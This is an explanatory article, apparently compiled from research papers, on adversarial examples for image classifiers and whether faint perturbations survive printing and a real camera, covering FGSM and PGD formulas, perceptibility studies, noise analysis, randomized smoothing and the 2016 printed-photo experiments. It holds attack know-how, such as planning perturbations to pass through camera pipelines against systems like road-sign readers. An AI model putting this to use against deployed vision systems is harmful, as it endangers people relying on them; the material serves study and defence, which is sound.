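# Adversarial examples in the physical world: do perturbations invisible to people survive a real camera?

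## What an invisible perturbation is, and what a camera does to it

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of the field by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), shows a picture that a standard image-recognition network labels "robin" with 98 percent confidence, then mislabels after an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Most people would think the two pictures were identical. The perturbation is the altered picture minus the original. The survey credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples, in a 2014 paper.

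In most research on adversarial examples, the attacker edits the pixel values in an image file, and the model receives exactly those values. When the model gets its images from a camera over a road or a doorway, the attacker can change only what is in front of the lens. That change goes through printing, lighting, optics, a sensor and several rounds of processing before it reaches the model. Whether a change too faint for people to notice survives these steps matters for every system that acts on camera images, such as a car that brakes for a stop sign.

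### How an attacker computes a perturbation

A digital colour picture stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Attackers usually limit how much they change any of these numbers, and they write the limit as ε (epsilon). Mathematicians call this an l-infinity bound. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 becomes 8/255.

Within the limit the attacker needs a direction for each number, up or down. Training a model relies on a loss L(x, y), which measures how wrong the model's output is for picture x with correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, ∇ₓL, gives for every pixel value the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. The fast method (FGSM, for fast gradient sign method) keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every value by the full ε:

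x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The iterative method (PGD, for projected gradient descent) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) )

Here "clip" moves any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. For example, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 steps, each a quarter of ε.

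A toy model takes four grey pixels, a, b, c and d, and computes the score 0.5a − 0.3b + 0.2c − 0.4d. It labels the picture "dog" if the score is negative and "cat" if it is positive. If the pixels are 100, 120, 130 and 110, the score is 50 − 36 + 26 − 44 = −4, so the label is "dog". To change the label, the attacker raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others. With ε = 3 the pixels become 103, 117, 133 and 107, and the score rises by 4.2 to 0.2, so the label becomes "cat". The iterative method with α = 2 would move the first pixel to 102 and then to 104, which clipping returns to 103. It would end at the same picture because this model's weights never change. In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the iterative method can reverse a pixel's direction when the best direction flips, and it usually finds a stronger perturbation within the same ε.

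Both formulas need the gradient, and so they need the model's parameters. An attacker who has them works white-box. An attacker without them works black-box, either by sending the model many queries or by computing the perturbation on a substitute model and hoping that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. (Guo and colleagues add a grey-box case, where the attacker knows the architecture, say, but not the parameters.)

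Perturbations transfer better between similar models. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven programs that tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a random generated picture above a random real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With ε = 16 and full access, the iterative method pushed all seven scores to 0.05 or below, meaning the programs nearly always ranked the real picture higher. Perturbations computed on one program built on CLIP, a widely used pretrained image model, cut the scores of the other CLIP-based programs by at least 78 percent, but cut the scores of two programs of an older design by at most 5.5 percent. When they attacked six programs jointly and tested the one left out, its score fell by 55 to 98 percent. As a control, they added random noise under the same limits. Across the values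 of ε they tried, noise cut the score of the program left out by 10 to 16 percent on average, while the joint attack cut it by 65 to 87 percent, so the direction of the change did far more harm than its size.

What counts as a successful attack also depends on the kind of model. A classifier gives one label for a whole picture, and an attack succeeds when that label is wrong. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence, so it can miss an object, invent one, misplace a box or mislabel what is inside. Guo and colleagues list separate measures for detectors, including the share of objects that disappear. An attack's success rate on a classifier is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on a detector, which examines many overlapping regions and may still find an object in one region when the attack has hidden it in another.

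### Three meanings of "invisible"

Papers on physical attacks use "invisible" loosely. A perturbation may be too faint to detect, like the one on the robin. It may also lie outside human vision but within the camera's. Cameras record infrared light that the eye does not, and when a lamp flickers too fast for the eye, a rolling-shutter sensor, which records a picture row by row, turns the flicker into stripes. Or the perturbation may be plainly visible but unremarkable, such as a sticker that passes for graffiti or the printed spectacle frames that Guo and colleagues mention among attacks on face recognition. Success with infrared light or a sticker is not evidence that a faint perturbation survives a camera. The limit ε is relevant only to faintness, and is only a proxy for it.

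### Why a small ε does not guarantee that nobody sees the change

Researchers often treat pixel distance as a measure of how visible a perturbation is, on little evidence. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured perturbations by ε or a related pixel distance. Half of those did so because earlier papers had, and none of the rest offered evidence that the measure matched human vision.

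Sen and colleagues then tested whether ε matches what people can see. They showed people a photograph and let them strengthen a perturbation one notch at a time until they could just notice it; 42 of 68 participants passed the attention checks. The threshold varied between patterns on the same photograph, which it would not do if ε captured visibility. On a picture of a cat, the median participant noticed a change to a box of 8 by 12 pixels at 35 steps, and a change to a box of 101 by 101 at only 12. The number of altered pixels did not explain the differences either. A change to 288 red values scattered at random became noticeable at 62 steps, and a change to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at 37.

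The thresholds for noticing the attacks themselves were low. On a picture of a panda, the median participant noticed the fast method's pattern when the changes totaled 1,068,581 steps across 268,203 values, or about 4 steps per value. Participants could flip back to the original at will, which few people passing a road sign can do.

Other viewing tests give roughly similar figures. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to sort photographs of birds into altered and unaltered. Viewers did poorly at ε = 1 and 2, caught more than half of the altered pictures at 4, and caught over 80 percent at 8. They also had help, since the instructions included examples and told them to look for changes. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people viewed originals and altered copies side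 by side and rated the difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying). The mean rating stayed below 2 for ε from 1 to 8 and exceeded 2.5 at 16 and 32.

Whether people can see a perturbation depends on the picture's content as much as on the perturbation's size. *Active Image Indexing* (2022), which describes a way to alter pictures slightly so that a database can recognise copies of them, includes a seascape in which ε = 4 leaves a visible pattern on the flat sea and sky. A second version, with changes of up to 23 steps concentrated where texture hides them, looks much cleaner.

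Many papers don't ask people whether they can see the perturbation, and instead compute a similarity score between the original and perturbed pictures. Three scores are common. PSNR, in decibels, is based on the average squared change, and higher means closer. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS measures the distance between the two pictures' features in a trained neural network, so lower means closer. Recent papers that use these scores disagree about what counts as invisible.

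At ε = 8, Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured a mean LPIPS of 0.067 for their perturbation, compared with 0.006 and 0.074 for two harmless edits, resaving the picture as a high-quality JPEG and cropping two pixels and resizing. They report that close inspection reveals the change in a minority of pictures, and they "make no claim of invisibility". Eddoubi and colleagues also decline to call their perturbations imperceptible at any ε of 8 or more. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) does not call its perturbations imperceptible even at ε = 2, noting that a claim about human perception would need its own evaluation. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), however, call ε = 16 "visually indistinguishable" in *Seeing No Evil*.

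| Source | ε | SSIM | LPIPS | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (medians, successful attacks) | 2 | 0.978 | 0.0063 | 43.8 |
| *Active Image Indexing* (one picture) | 4 | 0.91 | – | 36.4 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues (means) | 8 | 0.892 | 0.067 | – |
| Eddoubi and colleagues (means) | 8 | 0.85 | 0.09 | – |
| Eddoubi and colleagues (means) | 16 | 0.63 | 0.24 | – |
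| Li and colleagues | 16 | 0.990 | – | 28.2 |

The two rows for ε = 16 are hard to reconcile. If every value changed by the full 16 steps, PSNR would be 24 decibels. The 28.2 decibels for Li and colleagues' pictures corresponds to a typical change of about 10 steps, so many of their pixels stayed well inside the limit. That probably does not explain the whole gap between SSIM values of 0.990 and 0.63, though SSIM also depends on how much detail the pictures contain and the size at which it is computed. Viewers in the pose-estimation study, who saw the original alongside, rated ε = 16 as closer to annoying than to merely perceptible, which is evidence against "indistinguishable".

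The scores have their own faults. In the comparison by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, the two-pixel crop, which hardly anyone would notice, scored 0.696 on SSIM, far worse than the attack. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports two attacks with the same ε and the same SSIM of about 0.96, but LPIPS of 0.24 and 0.38. The evidence on LPIPS is mixed. A viewing study in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that it tracked human judgement better than SSIM or plain pixel distance, but *Active Image Indexing* found it weaker than older hand-built models of vision when the changes are very small, which is the range that matters here. A reasonable reading is that most viewers would miss an ε of 1 or 2, that 4 is borderline and depends on the picture, and that 8 is visible to people looking for it.

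### One pixel on its way through the imaging pipeline

Suppose an attacker raises a pixel's value from 120 to 124. Each stage of the imaging pipeline, which is everything between the printed surface and the model's input, affects that difference of 4.

Even saving the file can weaken a perturbation slightly, because files store pixel values as whole numbers. Rounding completely erased the changes in 7,042 of the 120,000 altered pictures that Khanmohammadi and colleagues produced. But the effect is usually negligible. Eddoubi and colleagues found that saving their pictures in a lossless format changed no program's score by more than 0.01. They avoided JPEG because they wanted the attacker's best case.

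The printer converts red, green and blue into amounts of ink. It cannot match every colour on a screen, so 124 may come out looking like 115 or 135. This shift is often larger than the perturbation, but neighbouring pixels of similar colour shift together, so part of the difference between 120 and 124 remains. The printer then has to reproduce pale tones. Most printers cannot lay down paler ink, so they use halftoning, which imitates a pale tone by leaving more paper bare between dots. If a grid of 8 by 8 dots covers one image pixel, it offers 65 shades about 4 steps apart, and the attacker's whole change amounts to a single dot. Halftoning removes detail, and the uneven spread of ink adds a little randomness.

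Illumination multiplies the light a pixel reflects, so halving it halves the light from both the original and perturbed versions and leaves their ratio unchanged. A yellow lamp shifts colour, while glare adds the same light everywhere and reduces contrast. These effects aren't random within one photograph, but the attacker can rarely predict them.

The lens removes detail by spreading the light from each point over its neighbours. How much this weakens a perturbation depends on the perturbation's pattern. Suppose a blur gives each pixel half of its own light and a quarter of the light from the neighbour on either side. If the changes along a row are +4, −4, +4, −4, each +4 pixel ends with 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, the −4 pixels also cancel to 0, and the perturbation disappears. A row of +4, +4, +4, +4 would be unchanged. Gradient methods often produce changes that alternate over short distances, the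 kind of pattern that blur weakens most.

The sensor next samples the image. Its pixels do not line up with the printed pixels, so each one averages parts of several printed pixels. This removes detail and can also create false coarse patterns where the printed pattern is finer than the sensor's grid. A hand movement of a fraction of a millimetre changes the alignment, so the effect differs from one photograph to the next. The sensor then adds noise, which is truly random and whose size has to be calculated separately.

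Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, through a mosaic of filters that is typically half green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. If the 124 was a red value, there is a three in four chance that no sensor pixel measured red at that spot. Colour reconstruction therefore removes detail, especially fine colour detail. At about the same stage, the camera adjusts white balance and tone, which shifts colour. Denoising software then smooths small variations and keeps strong edges. This reduces random noise but also removes detail, because a faint, fine-grained perturbation resembles noise.

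JPEG compression removes detail from a picture without adding randomness. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of 64 standard patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern. A perturbation that changes each pixel by plus or minus 4, with unrelated signs from pixel to pixel, spreads over all 64 patterns with a typical strength of 4 in each. At a middling quality setting, the usual rounding intervals run from 10 to 121, so in a smooth part of the picture most of the perturbation rounds to zero. JPEG also commonly stores colour at half the resolution of brightness, which removes more detail.

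Finally, software crops the photograph and shrinks it to the model's input size, often between 200 and 300 pixels a side for a classifier. Shrinking averages many pixels into one, which removes noise as well as any remaining fine detail.

### How large the noise is beside ε

A sensor pixel converts photons into electrons. Photons arrive at random moments, so the number of electrons varies from one exposure to the next, even under perfectly steady light. Because the arrivals are independent, the standard deviation of that number is the square root of its mean. A pixel on a small sensor might plausibly collect 10,000 electrons when it photographs something white. The noise is then √10,000 = 100 electrons, or 1 percent, which is about 2.5 steps on a scale of 0 to 255 before tone adjustment.

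A pixel with a quarter of the light collects 2,500 electrons and has a noise of 50 electrons, or 1.3 steps. Cameras brighten the darker tones before they store a picture, and with a typical tone curve the noise comes to about 1.2 stored steps in both pixels. In a dim room, with a tenth of the light and the signal amplified to compensate, white corresponds to 1,000 electrons. The noise is then 32 electrons, or 8 steps before tone adjustment and almost 4 after it. Read noise, which comes from the electronics, adds perhaps 3 electrons at any light level. The two kinds of noise combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so read noise adds almost nothing to a photon noise of 100 electrons (√(100² + 3²) ≈ 100.04). In deep shadow, where a pixel collects 25 electrons and the photon noise is 5, it raises the total to 5.8.

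The camera's distance from the print also affects how much noise reaches the model. If the print fills a photograph 3,000 pixels high and software shrinks it to 300, each pixel of the model's input averages about 100 sensor pixels, which reduces the noise by up to a factor of ten. If the print takes up only a tenth of the photograph's height, each input pixel comes from about one sensor pixel, and the noise isn't reduced.

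A perturbation with ε between 2 and 4, which most viewers miss or barely notice, is about as large as the noise of a single sensor pixel in ordinary or dim light. Size alone doesn't determine whether the perturbation still works, because the noise shifts each pixel up or down at random, while the perturbation shifts all of them to favour the same wrong answer.

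## Why random noise alone does not cancel a directed change, 2014 to 2016

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples fool neural networks because the networks behave too much like linear models. In a linear model, the errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary, so a picture well past the boundary stays there when noise is added. Earlier explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks and placed the errors in tiny pockets scattered among correctly labelled pictures. If that were right, a camera should be a good defence, because slight sensor noise would move a picture out of its pocket.

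### The linear argument

In a linear model, such as the four-pixel "dog" and "cat" example, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Call the weights w₁ to w_d, where d is the number of values. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the score shifts it by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Every term has the same sign, so the shift grows in proportion to d while the change at each pixel stays the same size.

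Independent noise with standard deviation σ at each value also shifts the score, but some terms push it up and others push it down. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

σ · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

which grows only with the square root of d.

In the four-pixel example the absolute weights add up to 1.4, and the root of the summed squares is 0.73. The directed change of 3 steps moved the score by 4.2, while noise of 3 steps would typically move it by 2.2, so with four pixels direction is worth only a factor of two. For a large picture, suppose the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero. Their average absolute value is then √(2/π), or about 0.8, times their root mean square, and the directed shift exceeds the typical noise shift by a factor of

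(ε/σ) · √(2d/π)

A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If ε is 2, which most viewers would miss, and σ is 4, roughly the noise of a small sensor in a dim room, the factor is ½ × 413, or about 207. The noise's combined effect on the score is therefore about 200 times smaller than the perturbation's, even though the noise is twice as large at each pixel.

Some of the assumptions favour the attacker. If only 1 percent of the values had any weight, the factor would fall tenfold, to about 21. Camera noise is also correlated between pixels, because colour reconstruction and denoising spread each pixel's error over its neighbours. If the noise were identical within groups of 16 values, and the values in each group had the same weight, noise would have four times the effect and the factor would be about 52. Either correction alone would still leave the factor far above 1. *Robustness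 of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the theory to correlated noise, sparse noise and the noise that rounding causes.

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested the argument on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, where the argument holds exactly. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. That is a large ε, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people still read them easily. On GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, changing each value by a single step was enough to make the network confidently mislabel one picture. When they gradually increased ε along the attack's direction, the wrong labels persisted over a wide range, which would be unlikely if adversarial examples lay only in tiny pockets.

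They also tested whether training on noise would protect a deeper network that reads digits. With ordinary training, the network misread 89.4 percent of the adversarial pictures made by the fast method. Training on randomly perturbed copies, with noise up to the same ε, left the error rate at 86.2 percent for one kind of noise and 90.4 percent for another. Training on adversarial copies cut the error rate to 17.9 percent. Random noise almost never points in the attack's direction, so training on it does little to help a network resist the attack.

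### Random and worst-case changes in deep networks

Deep networks are not linear, so the calculation could simply be wrong for them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out when it carries over. They measured a change by its length, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, which mathematicians call the l2 norm. Let r be the length of the shortest change that carries a picture over the boundary to another label. For a linear classifier, a change in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as r to do the same. (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already separated the two kinds of robustness.)

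The 2016 analysis also covers attackers who only partly control the perturbation. Suppose an attacker must build it from m randomly chosen patterns but can combine them in the most damaging way. The shortest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one, where d is the number of input dimensions. If m is 1 percent of d, it is only ten times as long and may still be too faint to see.

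For a curved boundary, the result holds only if the boundary is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. The ball's radius must be at least 5d/m times the picture's distance from the boundary. This is 500 times the distance when m is 1 percent of d, and more than 750,000 times for a single random direction in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture. Nobody has shown that the boundaries of real networks are that flat.

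Their experiments used four networks, two for small pictures and two for photographs, with 1,000 pictures for each. They restricted the attacker to random subspaces (all the combinations of m random patterns), with m ranging from d/100 to d. The average change the attacker needed was at most 10 percent longer than √(d/m) predicts, and at most 4 percent longer for VGG-19, the larger of the two photograph networks. For purely random noise, they show one example, a photograph of a cauliflower that a network classified as an artichoke only when the noise was plainly visible. The evidence is therefore strong for changes that are mostly random and slightly directed, but weaker for noise alone.

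Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the relationship round and used a model's error rate in noise to predict how far away its nearest error lies. If the boundary is flat and the model misreads a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, the distance is

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. Take σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 steps, and an error rate of 1 percent. The nearest error is then at a distance of 0.23. In a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels the noise itself has a length of about 5.5, more than 20 times as far. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values, a length of 0.23 comes to about one step each. A model can be right on 99 out of 100 heavily speckled copies and still fail on a clean copy with a one-step change.

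They checked the formula on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a set of larger ones in 1,000 classes. For most pictures, the nearest error that an iterative attack could find was close to the predicted distance. The prediction was furthest off for a network trained on adversarial examples, whose errors were further away than predicted. Another exception was a network for handwritten digits, also trained on adversarial examples, which resisted small perturbations better but did no better in noise.

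Ford and colleagues' other result holds for any model and any shape of boundary. If the model misreads a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender, because any other shape with the same error rate puts the errors closer. Suppose a camera with 4 steps of noise photographs one scene many times and the model misreads 1 percent of the exposures. At least half of the exposures then lie within 0.037 of an error, which is less than a fiftieth of a step per value in a picture of 299 by 299 pixels. An attacker may still be unable to reach those errors, since the nearest one may differ from exposure to exposure and the attacker has to print the perturbation before knowing the noise.

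### What has to survive the camera

A classifier's margin is the amount by which the score of the right label exceeds the score of the runner-up. In a file, the attacker needs a perturbation whose push, meaning its total effect on that difference, exceeds the margin. In front of a camera, the part of the push that remains after blur, resampling and misalignment must exceed the margin, with a little to spare for noise:

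surviving push > margin + allowance for noise

If the push exceeds the minimum needed by two standard deviations of the noise's effect, the attack works in about 98 percent of exposures. In the example with ε = 2 and σ = 4, the push in the file is 207 standard deviations, so this margin is about 1 percent of the push.

Loss of detail is a greater threat than noise because it can shrink the push to a small fraction of its size. Suppose the push in the file is four times the margin, and the camera's optics and processing leave a tenth of it. The remaining push is 0.4 of the margin, so the attack fails, even though that push is still about 20 times the typical effect of the noise. Extra pixels don't help if each loses the same share. Greater distance adds to the loss because the print covers fewer sensor pixels. Misalignment can even reverse the push. If a perturbation alternates between +4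 and −4 along a row to match weights that alternate in sign, a shift of one pixel lines up every +4 with a negative weight, and the perturbation strengthens the correct label. Real networks tolerate small shifts better than this linear example suggests. Experiments from 2016 onward measured the damage from noise and blur separately.

An attacker who plans for the camera loses less of a perturbation's effect. Suppose an imaging pipeline transmits a random 1 percent of the independent patterns a picture can contain. If the attacker ignores this and prints the perturbation that works best on the digital file, an average of 1 percent of its push on the classifier survives. Searching only among the patterns that get through yields a perturbation of the same length that keeps 10 percent of that push, by Fawzi and colleagues' √(d/m) rule, where d is the total number of independent patterns and m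 is the number transmitted.

A real camera keeps coarse patterns and loses fine ones, rather than removing patterns at random, so an attack's chances depend on how much the network relies on coarse patterns. A demonstration by Fawzi and colleagues suggests that an attack can still work under a structured restriction. They built the perturbation only from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions, which left about one dimension in 228. The resulting picture looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

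Defences that deliberately remove image detail have often failed against attackers who allow for them. Ford and colleagues list JPEG compression, random resizing and coarser rounding of pixel values among published defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Those tests used digital files, where the attacker controls every pixel that enters the defence, so they don't establish how much of a perturbation a real lens and sensor remove.

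### Changes smaller than one step, and averages over many frames

Saving a picture as an 8-bit file discards any change smaller than one step, so Goodfellow and colleagues started from the premise that a sensible classifier should not respond to such a change. Rounding did erase some of the perturbations that Khanmohammadi and colleagues computed. In a camera, however, noise enters before the rounding and lets changes smaller than one step affect the recorded picture.

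Suppose the light on a pixel corresponds to a value of 120.3. Without noise, the camera records 120 every time and loses the 0.3. With noise of about one step, it records 119, 120, 121 and occasionally other values, in proportions that average 120.3. Engineers sometimes add noise on purpose for this effect, which they call dithering. Bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of half a step is enough to bring the average within 0.003 of the true value. One reading of one pixel cannot recover the 0.3, but a classifier's score adds up hundreds of thousands of pixels. With ε = 0.5 and the 1.2 steps of noise that a small sensor might produce in good light, the directed shift under the linear formula is still about 170 times the noise shift, even with rounding error included.

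Video makes a static perturbation stand out further from the noise. Averaging 30 frames, one second of ordinary video, divides independent noise by √30, so noise of 4 steps falls to 0.7. A perturbation on a printed sign in front of a fixed camera is the same in every frame, so averaging preserves it. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces noise by the same rule but also weakens any fine pattern. From a moving car, the sign's alignment with the sensor changes from frame to frame, so averaging the frames blurs the perturbation too. A majority vote over frames will suppress an attack that works only occasionally, but will make one that works in most frames look more reliable than it was in any single frame.

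### Adding noise on purpose

Sensor noise is weak, and a designer could add far more. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how much protection this can guarantee. Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change shorter than

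R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. The reason is that a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the shares of the vote can't change much. Nothing in the proof depends on how the underlying classifier works, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still relies on the certificate for that reason.

If σ is 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, and 99 percent of the copies agree, the certified length R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 4 steps gives a change of length 6.1, about ten times R. Covering that length with the same agreement would require a σ of 2.6, and noise of more than twice the full range would leave little of the picture to classify. Noise of 4 steps, the level of a camera in a dim room, gives a certified length of only 0.036, which is about a fortieth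 of a step per value when spread evenly over the picture.

In Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the method labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label stays the same within the stated radius.

| Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
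| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The certified radius R is a lower bound on robustness, so with a radius of 0.58, a change of length 0.6 may still fail to fool the classifier. Cohen and colleagues call their bound tight because any change longer than R would fool some classifier with the same voting shares. That worst-case classifier is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the change, and a particular deep network may withstand much larger changes. The gap between 0.58 and 6.1 therefore means that the proof can't rule out a faint perturbation, but it doesn't show that one exists.

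Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing never changes the label a linear classifier gives, even though the label is now chosen by a vote over noisy copies of the input. Noise can improve only a classifier whose decision boundary bends, by averaging over the bends.

A camera also doesn't take a majority vote over many noisy copies of a picture. A photograph is a single noisy copy, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per picture for their certificates, which took 110 seconds each on ImageNet. They also trained their classifiers on noisy pictures, because a network trained without heavy noise classifies heavily noisy pictures badly. Even with such training, many errors remain. Ford and colleagues trained a network at σ = 0.15 until it classified 99.9 percent of its training pictures correctly, but it reached only 77.5 percent on new pictures with the same noise.

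Recent work has improved the method without removing the trade-off. Sun, Mao and Vechev (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025) note that no single noise level works well at both small and large radii, so they use a second smoothed model to choose the level for each picture. They report advantages of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 percent on ImageNet at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, with about 60 percent more computation. Those radii are still far below 6.1.

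Another approach adds noise to pictures, then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to clean up noisy pictures, before an ordinary classifier labels them. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) tested this cleaning on 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that the more noise they added, the more the cleaned versions differed from the originals. They retrained the classifier on the cleaning errors that confused it most, which raised its certified accuracy. Smoothing can greatly reduce accuracy on unattacked photographs. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), a classifier that scores 88.6 percent on ImageNet by itself scored 70, 60 and 48 percent in three smoothed settings.

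The computation needed for certification is falling faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification with nearly a tenth of the usual computation and much higher certified accuracy. It treats the network as linear near each picture, an approximation that Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't require.

### Where the linear argument fails

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear around a picture. Many image networks consist of linear pieces. The output is exactly linear inside each piece, and the weights change at its edge. The paper gives a way to locate every edge along a straight line between two pictures. The line from an original to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, and the fast method's directions tended to cross more of them than random directions.

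The paper concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption, which is true if the explanation is taken literally. But a surface with many slight bends can still be nearly flat overall, and measurements by Fawzi and colleagues and by Ford and colleagues suggest that this is mostly true of the boundaries of the networks they tested. The linear calculation therefore seems to be a fair guide to how random and directed changes compare in size, though it poorly predicts what any particular perturbation will do after a camera has altered it.

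The bends probably matter most for finely tuned perturbations. The iterative method's perturbation may depend on weights that hold only in one small region. Noise, blur or a slight shift puts the photograph in a different region, where some of the pixel changes may push the wrong way. Noise can then weaken the attack in a way that the factor of 207 leaves out. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips is also vulnerable, because its perturbation barely exceeds the margin. The fast method takes only one step and cannot exploit such detail, so its cruder perturbation might lose less of its effect in a camera.

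## The first printed and photographed examples, 2016

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio altered pictures to fool an image classifier, printed them on an office printer, photographed the prints with a hand-held phone and gave the photographs back to the same classifier. They did not adapt the perturbations to the printer or the camera, so the experiment measured how well an ordinary digital attack survives being printed and photographed.

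The classifier was Inception v3, a Google network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The attackers worked white-box and used the fast method, the iterative method (which they call "basic iterative") and the least-likely-class method. Like the iterative method, the least-likely-class method takes many small steps within ε, but it steers the picture towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet contains many similar classes, so an attack that aims for any wrong label may only change one breed of sled dog to another. The least likely label for a dog is usually something quite different, such as an airplane.

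Kurakin and colleagues first tested the attacks on image files, using 50,000 pictures and values of ε from 2 to 128. They measured how often the network's first choice was right (top-1 accuracy) and how often the right label was among its first five (top-5 accuracy). The fast method halved top-1 accuracy even at ε = 2, but raising ε to 32 lowered it only a little further. The least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most pictures even when ε was small. For the prints, they kept ε at 16 or below because they reasoned that people would see such changes as slight noise, if at all.

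### From the file to the photograph

Each printed sheet held several pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one altered version, and had a QR code in every corner. Kurakin and colleagues printed the sheets on a Ricoh office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed them with a Nexus 5X phone. They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page in normal indoor light, without carefully controlling distance, angle or lighting. They wanted this variation because it might break perturbations that depend on exact pixel values.

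Software then located the QR codes, stretched the photograph until the codes were at their known positions, and cut out each picture at its original size. If it missed a code, every picture in that photograph was lost. These failures removed at most 10 percent of the pictures in any experiment, and usually 3 to 6 percent.

The QR codes, which a camera over a road would not have, probably helped the attack. They allowed each printed pixel to be moved back close to its original place in the frame, and misalignment can make a perturbation work against the attacker. The photographs in which the software missed a code were also probably the blurred or tilted ones.

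Kurakin and colleagues tested each attack at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. At each setting, they ran one experiment with 102 random pictures and another with 102 chosen ones. They chose pictures that the network classified correctly when clean but, when altered, gave a wrong label with at least 80 percent confidence, with the correct label outside its top five. The chosen pictures represent an attacker who can decide which picture to show and who tests it on a copy of the network before printing. The 24 experiments used about 2,450 pairs of clean and altered pictures.

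### The destruction rate

To measure how often photographing undoes an attack, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate. It is the share of working adversarial pictures that the network reads correctly again after a transformation. Let C be 1 when the network labels a picture correctly and 0 when it does not, let X be the clean picture and X_adv the altered one, and let T be the transformation, here printing, photographing and cropping. Then, summing over all the pictures,

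d = Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X_adv)) · C(T(X_adv)) / Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X_adv))

The denominator is the number of pictures on which the attack worked in the digital file. The numerator is the number of those pictures that the network classified correctly again in the photograph.

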